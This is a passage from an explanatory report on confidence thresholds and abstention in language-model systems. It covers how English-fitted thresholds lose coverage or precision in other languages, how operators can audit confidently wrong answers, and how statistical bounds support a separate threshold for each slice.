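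Lost coverage is a bigger drawback than labelling. At thresholds that restored 95% accuracy, coverage averaged 73% in the other languages and was 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Per 1,000 Tamil requests, the system would give 600 answers with 30 errors, compared with 800 answers with 80 errors at the English threshold. The new threshold would withhold 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least four times as bad as an abstention.

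Coverage falls this far partly because the models are less accurate in Tamil and partly because their confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones less well. AUROC was 0.895 on the English versions of the items and 0.853 on the Tamil ones.

Correcting the scores instead of the threshold gave mixed results. Temperature scaling with 500 examples from each language lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%, but with 50 it made no difference. For the 13 models built on Gemma 4, a temperature fitted only on English lowered ECE in the other languages from 4.0% to 3.0%, while separate temperatures for each language lowered it to 2.4%. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, the English temperature raised ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%.

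### Choosing a different model

In Tamil, the choice of model affected accuracy more than any threshold could. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer had released models built on Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, which lost 15.0 and 3.0 points respectively. The average accuracy of 90.0% at the English threshold therefore combines models with small losses in Tamil and models with large ones.

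The weakness was present before anyone trained these systems as decision models. Without that training, Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil and Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Du and colleagues trained their own versions of Qwen3.8 on 24,000 examples. The version trained only on English examples lost 19.6 points. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Tamil ones reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9, still about three times Gemma 4's loss.

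An English leaderboard doesn't show which model to choose for other languages. The leading model's overconfidence grew by 2.4 points outside English, while the 17th-place model's grew by only 0.1 points, and that model also lost the least accuracy. An English threshold might need little correction on average for a model like the one in 17th place, although particular languages and tasks could still differ.

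### Tests translated by a language model

Few labelled datasets exist in languages such as Tamil, so developers often ask a language model to translate an English one. Du and colleagues did this for 21% of their non-English items. On these, accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than in English, and the models were no more overconfident. On items that people had translated or written in the language, accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English and overconfidence was 1.9 points higher.

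The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so for a controlled comparison the researchers gave all 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from XNLI and from Belebele, a reading comprehension test. Models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

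| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, average | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English source, which makes the translation easier for other language models to handle. A Vietnamese test translated this way measures how well a system handles Vietnamese sentences that follow English phrasing. Real users don't write like that, so the system is likely to make more errors on their requests than on the test.

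Whether a test is translated by a language model or a person affects thresholds as well as accuracy. On XNLI in Vietnamese, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 2.4 points on the language model's translations and by 8.2 points on the human ones. A threshold fitted on the language model's translations would be too low for the human ones. Some human translations may contain mistakes that make a question unanswerable, so part of the lost accuracy may not be due to the models. The controlled comparison also used only one translator and two tests.

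Accuracy on safety questions fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. People had translated the Swahili toxicity items, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones, so the smaller drop in Tamil may come from an easier test.

*On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* reports that adding a small set of cheaply translated examples to the data used for fine-tuning or calibration made confidence scores more accurate in languages other than English. An operator could use such examples to improve the scores and reserve text written or translated by people for choosing and checking the threshold.

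### Coverage at the English error rate

Coverage can fall much further than it did in Tamil. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models in 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 professionally translated MMLU questions. The main analysis covers seven open models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They answered 69% of the questions correctly in English but only about 35% in the African languages, compared with 25% for guessing. AUROC for token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

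Grimbly measures how many African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its error rate when it answers every English question. The model starts with the questions it is most confident about and stops when answering more would push its error rate over that limit. On average, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions. Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%.

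This was a lenient target, since about 31% of the English answers were wrong. The measurement also favours the models, because Grimbly chose each threshold using the same answers that determined the error rate. A live system would need its threshold set in advance.

Low accuracy limits coverage even with a perfect confidence score, as it did for answers based on insufficient context. With the English error rate as the target, the same formula becomes:

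highest possible coverage = accuracy in the language / accuracy in English

This limit averaged 50.8% across the models. Low accuracy therefore accounts for the fall from 100% to 50.8%, and poor ranking accounts for the further fall to 7.6%.

Recalibration didn't recover any of that coverage. Grimbly fitted a separate Platt curve for each model and language, which lowered average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage on the same held-out questions stayed at 7.5%. The curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the most confident answers still include the same errors.

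Other confidence scores did no better. When Grimbly asked the models to state their confidence, AUROC in the African languages was 0.54. For three models, agreement among 10 or even 40 sampled answers gave no coverage at the English error rate.

Using a larger model didn't close the gap either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. None of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

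### Matching the difficulty of the questions

The lower AUROC in African languages, 0.60 compared with 0.82, may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the language. The questions were much harder for the models in African languages, and confidence may rank answers poorly on hard questions in any language.

A model's AUROC can differ between two languages even when its confidence works the same way in both. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy English questions correctly and 35% of hard ones, and gives every easy answer a score of 0.95 and every hard answer a score of 0.35. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, its AUROC across all of them is 0.83, because most right answers are easy and most wrong ones are hard. Among the hard questions alone it is 0.5, because they all have the same score. If every question in another language were hard for this model, its AUROC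 there would also be 0.5.

Grimbly therefore repeated the comparison with different sets of English questions. One version started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap in AUROC then almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages.

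Another version compared the languages on questions of equal difficulty, judged by how many of 5,226 other models had got the English version wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the questions.

The two results conflict because the comparisons control for different things. Selecting English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages leaves mainly questions on which the models' confidence is also unreliable in English. Matching questions by their difficulty in English leaves them harder in the African languages, where the models were less accurate at almost every difficulty level. Difficulty in English also correlated only weakly (0.35) with difficulty in the African languages. The data therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from less reliable confidence and how much from harder questions.

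Coverage is 7.6% either way, but the cause affects which remedy to try. If the confidence signal is weak, a different score might help, such as one from a probe. If the questions are too hard, the operator needs a model that understands the language better. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for the eight smaller models Grimbly tested, but closed only about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty.

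### Lost coverage or lost precision

When the English threshold was kept for other languages, Yao and colleagues found mainly a loss of coverage, while Du and colleagues found mainly a loss of precision. The difference depends mostly on whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

In the earlier example with scores of 0.95 and 0.55, a smaller share of answers scored 0.95 in Javanese than in English, but 95% of those were still right, so coverage halved and selective error stayed at 5%. If 60% of Javanese answers had scored 0.95, as in English, but only 85% of those had been right, coverage would have stayed the same and selective error would have tripled to 15%.

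The models that Yao and colleagues tested on MASSIVE were closer to the first case. On gpt-6-luna, coverage in Javanese was less than half of that in English, but selective error was only 3 points higher. The models in Du and colleagues' study were closer to the second case. Their coverage was 6 points lower in Tamil than in English, and their selective error rose from 5% to 10%.

The two studies look further apart than they are because they used different targets. Selective error outside English averaged 7.4% in Du and colleagues' study, and the highest selective error for any language on MASSIVE was 8.2% in the other. The 8.2% rate seems acceptable at a threshold of 0.9, but Du and colleagues fitted their threshold to a 5% error rate, so 7.4% was a failure.

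The type of task explains only part of the remaining difference. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew more on XNLI than on any other test, and Yao and colleagues also found a loss of precision there. But overconfidence also grew on MASSIVE, where Du and colleagues' models lost 5.5 points of accuracy and only 3.1 points of confidence. The studies also used different models, and Yao and colleagues included many languages with less training text, such as Javanese and Khmer.

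Results from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, suggest that the model alone can determine which kind of loss a reused threshold causes. They tested eight families of open models on MMLU questions that people had translated into 14 languages. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% in the other languages, mostly because it was underconfident. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. Even on the same questions, a shared threshold would tend to withhold LLaMA3's right answers in other languages and let through Aya's wrong ones.

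### Escalating to a larger model

When a system abstains by passing the question to a better model, the language with the most abstentions may benefit. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion. They tested three model families on three benchmarks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system ranked all the small model's answers by confidence and sent the least confident half to the larger model, which is equivalent to one global threshold.

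The share of requests escalated differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of family and benchmark, with an average of 44%. As in the tests by Yao and colleagues, the models were generally more confident in English, but here that meant English speakers got the better model less often.

Hossen and colleagues then escalated the least confident half within each language to the larger model, which amounts to a separate threshold for each language. Average accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other three languages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the global threshold in seven of the nine combinations. Equal access to the larger model therefore had little effect on overall accuracy, but it didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages.

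On one benchmark, MMLU-ProX-Lite, confidence was of little use to either policy. On this set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model could correct, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Even in the most confident fifth of answers, 63% to 86% were wrong, depending on the family. These are very small models, and even the larger ones answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

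### Reasoning in English

A model that writes out its reasoning can produce better confidence scores if it does so in English. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages. When they left the questions in their original language but told the models to reason in English, the uncertainty estimates became as good for languages with little training text as for those with a lot. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models mostly understand the questions but are less reliable when they have to write in the weaker language.

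Grimbly's smaller gain from translating whole questions suggests the opposite, since translation removes the weaker language. But the tests differ in important ways. Grimbly's models chose an option without writing any reasoning, and translation errors may have limited the gain.

If reasoning in English makes scores equally informative across languages, an English threshold is more likely to work in other languages. It could still fail, because scores can rank answers equally well in two languages but still be higher in one of them. Alfarano and colleagues also found that token probabilities were the better source of confidence for smaller models and stated confidence was better for larger ones. An operator who moves to a larger model may therefore need to change the score as well as the threshold.

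## Finding confidently wrong answers before launch

With a better confidence score, fewer wrong answers clear the threshold, but some still will. The highest-scoring ones are the hardest to remove, because a threshold high enough to stop them would also withhold most of the right answers. An operator therefore has to look for them directly, ideally before users find them.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

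Some confident errors come from false facts that a model learned in training. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. The researchers put each question six times to open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and kept only the questions that a model got right every time. They then asked these questions again with a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

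The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still had certainty above the threshold. In one test of Mistral, the threshold was only 0.5, so a stricter one would have stopped some of those errors. But in the same test, about 20% of the errors made by Mistral's instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more.

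The errors also tended to recur. Of the errors that Mistral made on TriviaQA with high token probability under at least one of two introductions, 28% appeared under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The introductions in that study were rather artificial, and one contained deliberate typing mistakes. A related study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more ordinary prompts. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly. With realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure.

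When given realistic prompts, Mistral wrongly answered about 9% of the Natural Questions items that it could answer correctly. About 40% of its errors on that dataset were above the certainty threshold when certainty was measured by token probability, and 20% were above it when measured by semantic entropy. Out of 1,000 questions that Mistral could answer, that would be roughly 92 errors, 18 to 36 of them with high certainty.

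Common remedies caught few of these errors. In the *HACK* tests, prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. Abstaining when certainty was low did somewhat better, but it was at an inherent disadvantage because the errors had been selected for high certainty. Probes on the model's activations did best, especially when their training examples had a larger share of high-certainty errors. In the earlier study, Simhi and colleagues compared three certainty-based methods, and checking the variety of sampled answers missed the most errors.

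Both studies used short factual questions and models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest models of late 2026.

### When a wrong answer is consistent

Training a model to predict its own accuracy can leave the same gap. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to estimate their chance of choosing the right option before answering a multiple-choice question. On topics held back from training, these estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated without this training.

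On questions far from the training data, however, the estimates followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Consistency measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. For M options, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, the formula is:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is 0 if all options have the same probability and 1 if a single option has a probability of 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and three others, including the right one, 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, although it has only a 1% chance of choosing the right answer. If an operator sampled 20 answers, all 20 would be the same wrong one more than half the time.

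When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the confidence estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic problems very similar to its training examples, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. A trained confidence score and repeated sampling may therefore miss the same errors in a slice that the training examples did not cover. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions that models answered without written reasoning.

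Token probability has a similar problem when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of the final answer then reflects how well the answer fits that reasoning, not how uncertain the model is about the answer. A wrong answer can therefore get a high probability if it follows from faulty reasoning.

### The steps of an audit

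Since no confidence score reliably exposes these errors, an audit has to compare answers with outside evidence. An operator could carry it out in nine steps:

1. Freeze the model version, prompt, tools, document index, reasoning effort and threshold.
2. List the slices, including overlaps where an error could do serious harm, such as safety decisions in Swahili.
3. Draw a random sample of answered requests from each slice to estimate its selective error.
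4. Search separately for the worst cases, and keep them out of the estimated error rates.
5. Label the answers using evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as an official record, a test result or a native speaker's judgement.
6. Rank the errors by severity, by the number of users exposed and by confidence.
7. Record the cause of each error, such as a missing document, a mistranslation or a misread image.
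8. Decide whether the remedy is a new threshold, another signal, a repair or withdrawal of the feature.
9. Check the result on cases that nobody has used in the earlier steps.

Test requests can come from a pilot or an older system's logs. They should resemble the expected traffic, because a random sample of them can only be used to estimate error for the kinds of request it contains.

The random and targeted samples have to stay separate because the random sample is used to estimate the error rate and the targeted sample is used to find failures, including rare ones. If testers look for failures and find 40 in 100 attempts, users will not necessarily see a 40% error rate. A random sample of 200 answers will probably miss an error that affects one answer in 1,000.

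### Weighting the random sample

An operator can also draw each random sample by confidence band to ensure that it contains enough high-scoring answers. The operator then needs to weight the bands. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.90 has given 10,000 answers, and the operator labels 200 from each of two bands.

| Confidence score | Answers given | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
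|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 4,000 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 320 |
| Above 0.99 | 6,000 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 19 | | 410 |

Dividing 19 errors by 400 labels gives 4.75%, which is too high because the lower band supplied half of the labels but only 40% of the answers. The correct estimate weights each band by its share of the answers:

0.4 × 8.0% + 0.6 × 1.5% = 4.1%

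Each labelled answer in the lower band represents 20 answers, while each one in the top band represents 30.

The three errors in the top band may deserve attention first, even though the lower band has more. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would remove the 320 errors in the lower band but none of the estimated 90 in the top band. If people review only low-scoring answers, nobody will check those 90 before they reach users. The three errors may also share a cause, such as an outdated document, that affects many other requests.

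Three errors are too few to show that the scores above 0.99 are too high. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 200 would contain at least three errors about a third of the time. The operator should label more answers from the top band before changing the scores, but can start looking into what caused these three now.

Bands of equal width work poorly when most scores are close together, because one band might contain nearly all the answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly stated a few high confidence values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. Bands with similar numbers of answers would work better, but many answers may have exactly the same score, and then confidence can't help rank them.

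### Which errors to fix first

The next step is to estimate how much harm each type of error would do. For an error found by targeted search, the operator can count the ordinary requests that match its pattern and label the answers to a random sample of them as right or wrong. If users ask about one card's payment deadline 300 times a month and 20% of the answers are wrong, they will receive about 60 wrong deadlines a month.

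The table ranks three hypothetical errors by multiplying their expected number by a severity weight.

| Error | Typical score | Expected errors per month | Severity weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives outdated opening hours | 0.93 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Gives the wrong payment deadline | 0.98 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Deletes the wrong customer record | 0.996 | 9 | 100 | 900 |

The rarest error ranks first only because of its severity weight. With a weight of 30 instead of 100, its total would be 270, the lowest of the three. The operator should therefore set the weights before seeing which errors the audit finds.

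The total leaves out confidence because the expected number already counts only answers that cleared the threshold. Confidence does matter when choosing a remedy, since a threshold of 0.95 would stop most of the wrong opening hours but not the deletions. It can also be used to rank errors with similar totals.

### Comparing answers from different models

If two models give incompatible answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. An operator can therefore use disagreement to choose which answers to label, even when the first model is confident.

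In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin (2026) used disagreement between model outputs to decide when to abstain from checking quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, reports of Muhammad's words and actions. They combined seven outputs from several families of models and withheld a judgement when too many outputs differed from the majority. Withholding 44% of the judgements gave 94% accuracy on the rest. The other 6% were wrong even though the outputs agreed relatively well, so this method would not have flagged them. The researchers chose the threshold on part of the same development set that they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new quotations could be lower.

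A second model helps more when it shares fewer errors with the first. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both got 9% to 16% wrong, depending on the pair and the dataset. If both models made the same number of errors, the second would fail on about 17% to 28% of the questions that the first got wrong.

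*HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, also found little overlap. For 518 of the questions, at least 85% of the human participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models.

Models' failures overlapped more in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on groups of four similar questions that are easy for people. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts. How the questions were chosen probably explains part of the difference. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, which favours weaknesses that models share, whereas *HumanVQA* selected its 518 questions by how well people did on them.

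Two models can also both get a question wrong but give different answers, and the disagreement would still alert the operator. This is less likely when a question has only a few possible answers, and impossible when it has only two. For such tasks, the operator should also label some of the answers on which the models agree.

### Repeating and rewording requests

Repeated attempts can expose errors that come and go, but they can't expose an error that occurs every time. Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds on 544 questions with and without images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model tried every question six times, from which the researchers calculated how often four attempts would all succeed. If c of the six attempts were right, the chance that four random ones are all right is:

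C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

If one of six attempts fails, the chance that four of them picked at random all succeed is 5/15, or 33%, although single-attempt accuracy is 83%. The table uses the study's published averages to divide the questions by what four attempts would show. The last column gives the share of groups in which all four attempts at each of the four questions would succeed.

| Model | All four right | Mixed | All four failed | All 16 right across a group |
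|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% | 25.6% |

Most questions that GPT-6 Luna failed at least once had mixed results, so repeating them would usually reveal a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the test, failed all four times on more than four fifths of the questions it failed at least once. Operators may therefore learn less from repeating the same request to a better model.

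Changing the wording or details was more revealing. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any failure had exactly one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six attempts. An auditor who tested only one version could easily miss the failure. Some variants had different right answers, so the auditor needs the correct answer to each one. Strict paraphrases should all have the same answer, so conflicting answers to them are enough to show that something is wrong.

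Paraphrasing a question doesn't expose a false fact that the model repeats under every wording. The experiments in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* can't show how common such errors are, because they began with questions that the models had answered correctly. In *HACK*, the models failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA questions and 62% of Natural Questions, and some of those failures could have been confident and consistent.

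*Humanity's First Exam* selected questions that had caused failures, so its failure rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. It also measured whether answers were right, not how confident the models were. Its results still suggest including a slice for requests with images in an audit, because misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. They also suggest testing with the reasoning setting that users will get, because low effort cut GPT-6.2 Astra's success across whole groups from 92.4% to 74.3%.

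### Paying people to find errors

People can invent requests that are missing from both the logs and the random sample. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would misjudge. The researchers were looking for "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. An operator can find low-confidence errors, or "known unknowns", by checking uncertain cases.

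Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find rare errors of this kind. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to check about 20,000 pages to find one miss. If the classifier also wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages, the same sample would contain about 1,000 of those errors.

The first version of the task didn't work well. Workers waited minutes to hours to learn whether they had found an error. After the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages it had flagged as hate speech, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong. The researchers then created separate tasks for the two types of error and paid more for errors the classifier had made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents each. Trusted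 reviewers checked the submissions.

In the final version, the hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% in a random sample spread evenly across confidence bands. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

This is good evidence that paying people to look for errors uncovers severe ones, but it doesn't measure how often those errors occur. An operator could run the same kind of task with people who know the area being tested, such as security engineers for code or native speakers for requests in Swahili. Payment should depend on how severe the error is as well as how confident the answer was, since a confident error can still be trivial.

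*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* suggests giving people something more specific to look for. Software first learns readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. Workers then see one rule at a time and try to find cases where it leads to the wrong answer. For a support system, a rule might be that any message containing "cancel" is a request to close an account, and a worker could test it with "Please don't cancel my account".

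### Searching for groups of errors

Guided search works through a fixed collection of unlabelled cases. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for classifiers that first groups confident predictions with similar features and scores. Each group has a short description that tells an operator what its members have in common.

The method then decides which group to sample next. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After trying every group once, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of:

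average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The search receives a reward for finding an error, minus a penalty for labelling. It therefore mostly returns to groups where it has found errors, but a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels keeps it checking the others.

One test used a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It confidently classified dogs of other colours as cats. The search used more of its labels on groups of white and brown dogs than on white cats, which the classifier usually got right. On these pictures, the search did better than random sampling, checking the least confident predictions, or choosing pictures unlike the training data.

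The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. The test favoured both assumptions, because the researchers had removed whole types of example from the training data. Errors that depend on unusual combinations of facts might not cluster. The experiments also used simple classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would work on long answers from a language model.

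Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out another weakness, which is that the search gets the same reward for finding a near-duplicate as for finding a new kind of error. In one of their tests, the best possible bandit strategy returned five very similar images, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. The search also gets the same reward for a rare error as for one that affects many users.

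They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

value = Σ (confidence of case x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

The sum covers all the confident predictions in the collection. A second tabby near a cage adds little because the first already covers similar pictures. An error in a new, crowded area adds much more. This approach achieved better coverage than bandit search on four datasets. It suits audits that aim to find as many kinds of error as possible, while bandit search may be more useful for collecting many examples of one kind.

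Both methods can support automatic slice discovery, in which software suggests slices the operator had not thought to define. But searching many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose software divides the traffic into 100 groups, each with a true error rate of 5%, and an operator labels 20 answers from each. About eight groups will contain at least three errors, an apparent error rate of 15% or more. Before treating a suspicious group as a slice, the operator should label new answers from it and check that the live system can recognise its members.

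### Errors in the labels

Labeling mistakes matter most in the top confidence band, where real errors are rare. In the example with 400 labels, the band above 0.99 had three errors and 197 right answers. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 1% of the right answers would raise the error count from three to about five.

Automatic comparison with a reference answer can wrongly mark many answers as errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been a synonym or slight variation of the reference, or no answer at all. Their rules were deliberately strict, so they probably removed some real errors too. For *HACK*, a manual check of 40 apparent errors found only one that was essentially right. The reliability of exact matching evidently depends on the model and its answer format.

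People also make mistakes, even on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to solve each of 315 draft questions, and 80.3% of the responses were right. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong responses to the person, not to a faulty question or reference answer. But a later audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining question groups for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. One person's label is therefore weak evidence of a severe or surprising error.

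Language models can label many more answers, but an operator needs to check both for right answers they reject and for wrong answers they accept. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers and Claude Fable 5.2 to review the failures. Claude flagged only 3% of the rejected answers as possibly right. That is reassuring, but the review didn't cover the roughly 52,900 attempts that Gemini accepted. If 1% of those were wrong, Gemini would have missed about 529 errors, compared with the 5,823 failures it recorded.

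In an audit, wrong answers that the judge accepts are a greater danger than correct answers it marks wrong, because the judge may have learned the same false fact as the model it grades. Experts should check every apparent error in the top band and a random sample of the answers the judge accepted. A judge given the source document or a test result relies less on its own knowledge, although the document can be wrong or the test incomplete.

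Judges can also disagree about why an answer failed. When Kelly and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 4 Carbon, it chose the same main cause as Claude in 84% of cases. But Claude found hedging in 19% of the failures, and Gemini 4 Carbon found it in 13%. An operator who plans an expensive repair based on a recorded cause should first confirm that cause by hand.

### Choosing and checking the remedy

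Raising the threshold is a good fix when the wrong answers score lower than most of the right ones. In the example with 10,000 answers, a threshold of 0.99 would withhold 320 wrong answers and 3,680 right ones. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 12.5 times as bad as an abstention. The operator may get a better trade-off by choosing a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, or by raising it for only some of the slices.

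If right and wrong answers have the same high scores, the system needs another signal, such as a probe, a check for sufficient context, or a second model. The operator should test that signal on the high-scoring errors, since a good average result can come entirely from easier cases.

Some causes of confident errors need to be repaired. Replacing an outdated document, for example, may correct every answer that relied on it, while a threshold could only withhold those answers. If neither a signal nor a repair works for a group of requests, the operator can withdraw the feature for that group. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest having the model abstain on all requests in any group where the search has found confident errors. This also blocks the right answers in the group, so the operator should estimate how many there are.

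Testing a repair only on the failures that prompted it would exaggerate its effect, because developers can correct those cases one by one without fixing the cause. The final check needs new examples of the same pattern and a new random sample, which can reveal errors the repair introduced elsewhere. If the system fails and developers use those cases to change it again, the next check needs another unseen set.

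## Setting a separate threshold for each slice

An operator has to set each slice's threshold using a limited number of labelled answers, and a threshold can look safe on a small sample by luck. A statistical bound on selective error guards against this, but it needs more labels for every additional slice and every additional threshold the operator tries.

### An upper bound on selective error

The operator first sets a limit on selective error, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. It then draws a random sample of requests from the slice, runs them through the live configuration and labels the answers. Random samples from an audit can be reused if nobody has used them to tune the system, but targeted samples can't. Samples weighted by confidence band need a different calculation.

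Suppose that, at some threshold, the system answers n of the sampled requests and gets k of them wrong. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to bound the true error rate. Their upper bound u is the error rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors with a probability of only δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

P(at most k errors in n answers, if the true error rate is u) = δ

The threshold passes if u is no higher than the limit. With no errors, the left side is (1 − u)ⁿ, so the smallest sample that can support a limit of α is:

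n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% limit, the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 answered examples without an error. For a 1% limit, the operator needs 299. If some answers are wrong, the 5% limit requires 93 answers with one error, 124 with two and 208 with five. Only answered requests count, so if the model answers half of the requests at a given threshold, the operator has to sample about 118 requests to get 59 answers.

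Good thresholds often fail when tested on samples this small. If the true error rate is 2%, well within the limit, all 59 answers will be right only 30% of the time.

The choice of bound can also determine whether any threshold is acceptable. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compare the Clopper-Pearson bound with Hoeffding's, which is simpler and adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. Even with no errors, Hoeffding's bound requires 600 answers to support a 5% limit. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on common-sense questions with that limit, Hoeffding's bound gave no acceptable threshold in 89 of 100 random splits of the data, while Clopper-Pearson gave one in every split.

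### Correcting for several slices and many thresholds

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With four slices, the chance that at least one bound is too low could approach 20%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of bounds, so each of the four slices gets 0.0125. Each slice then needs 86 answers without an error, for a total of 344.

The same problem arises within a slice. The operator wants the lowest threshold that passes because it gives the most coverage, but each additional threshold tested raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Dividing δ among 100 thresholds raises the minimum from 59 answers to 149, or to 176 per slice if the guarantee must hold for four slices at once.

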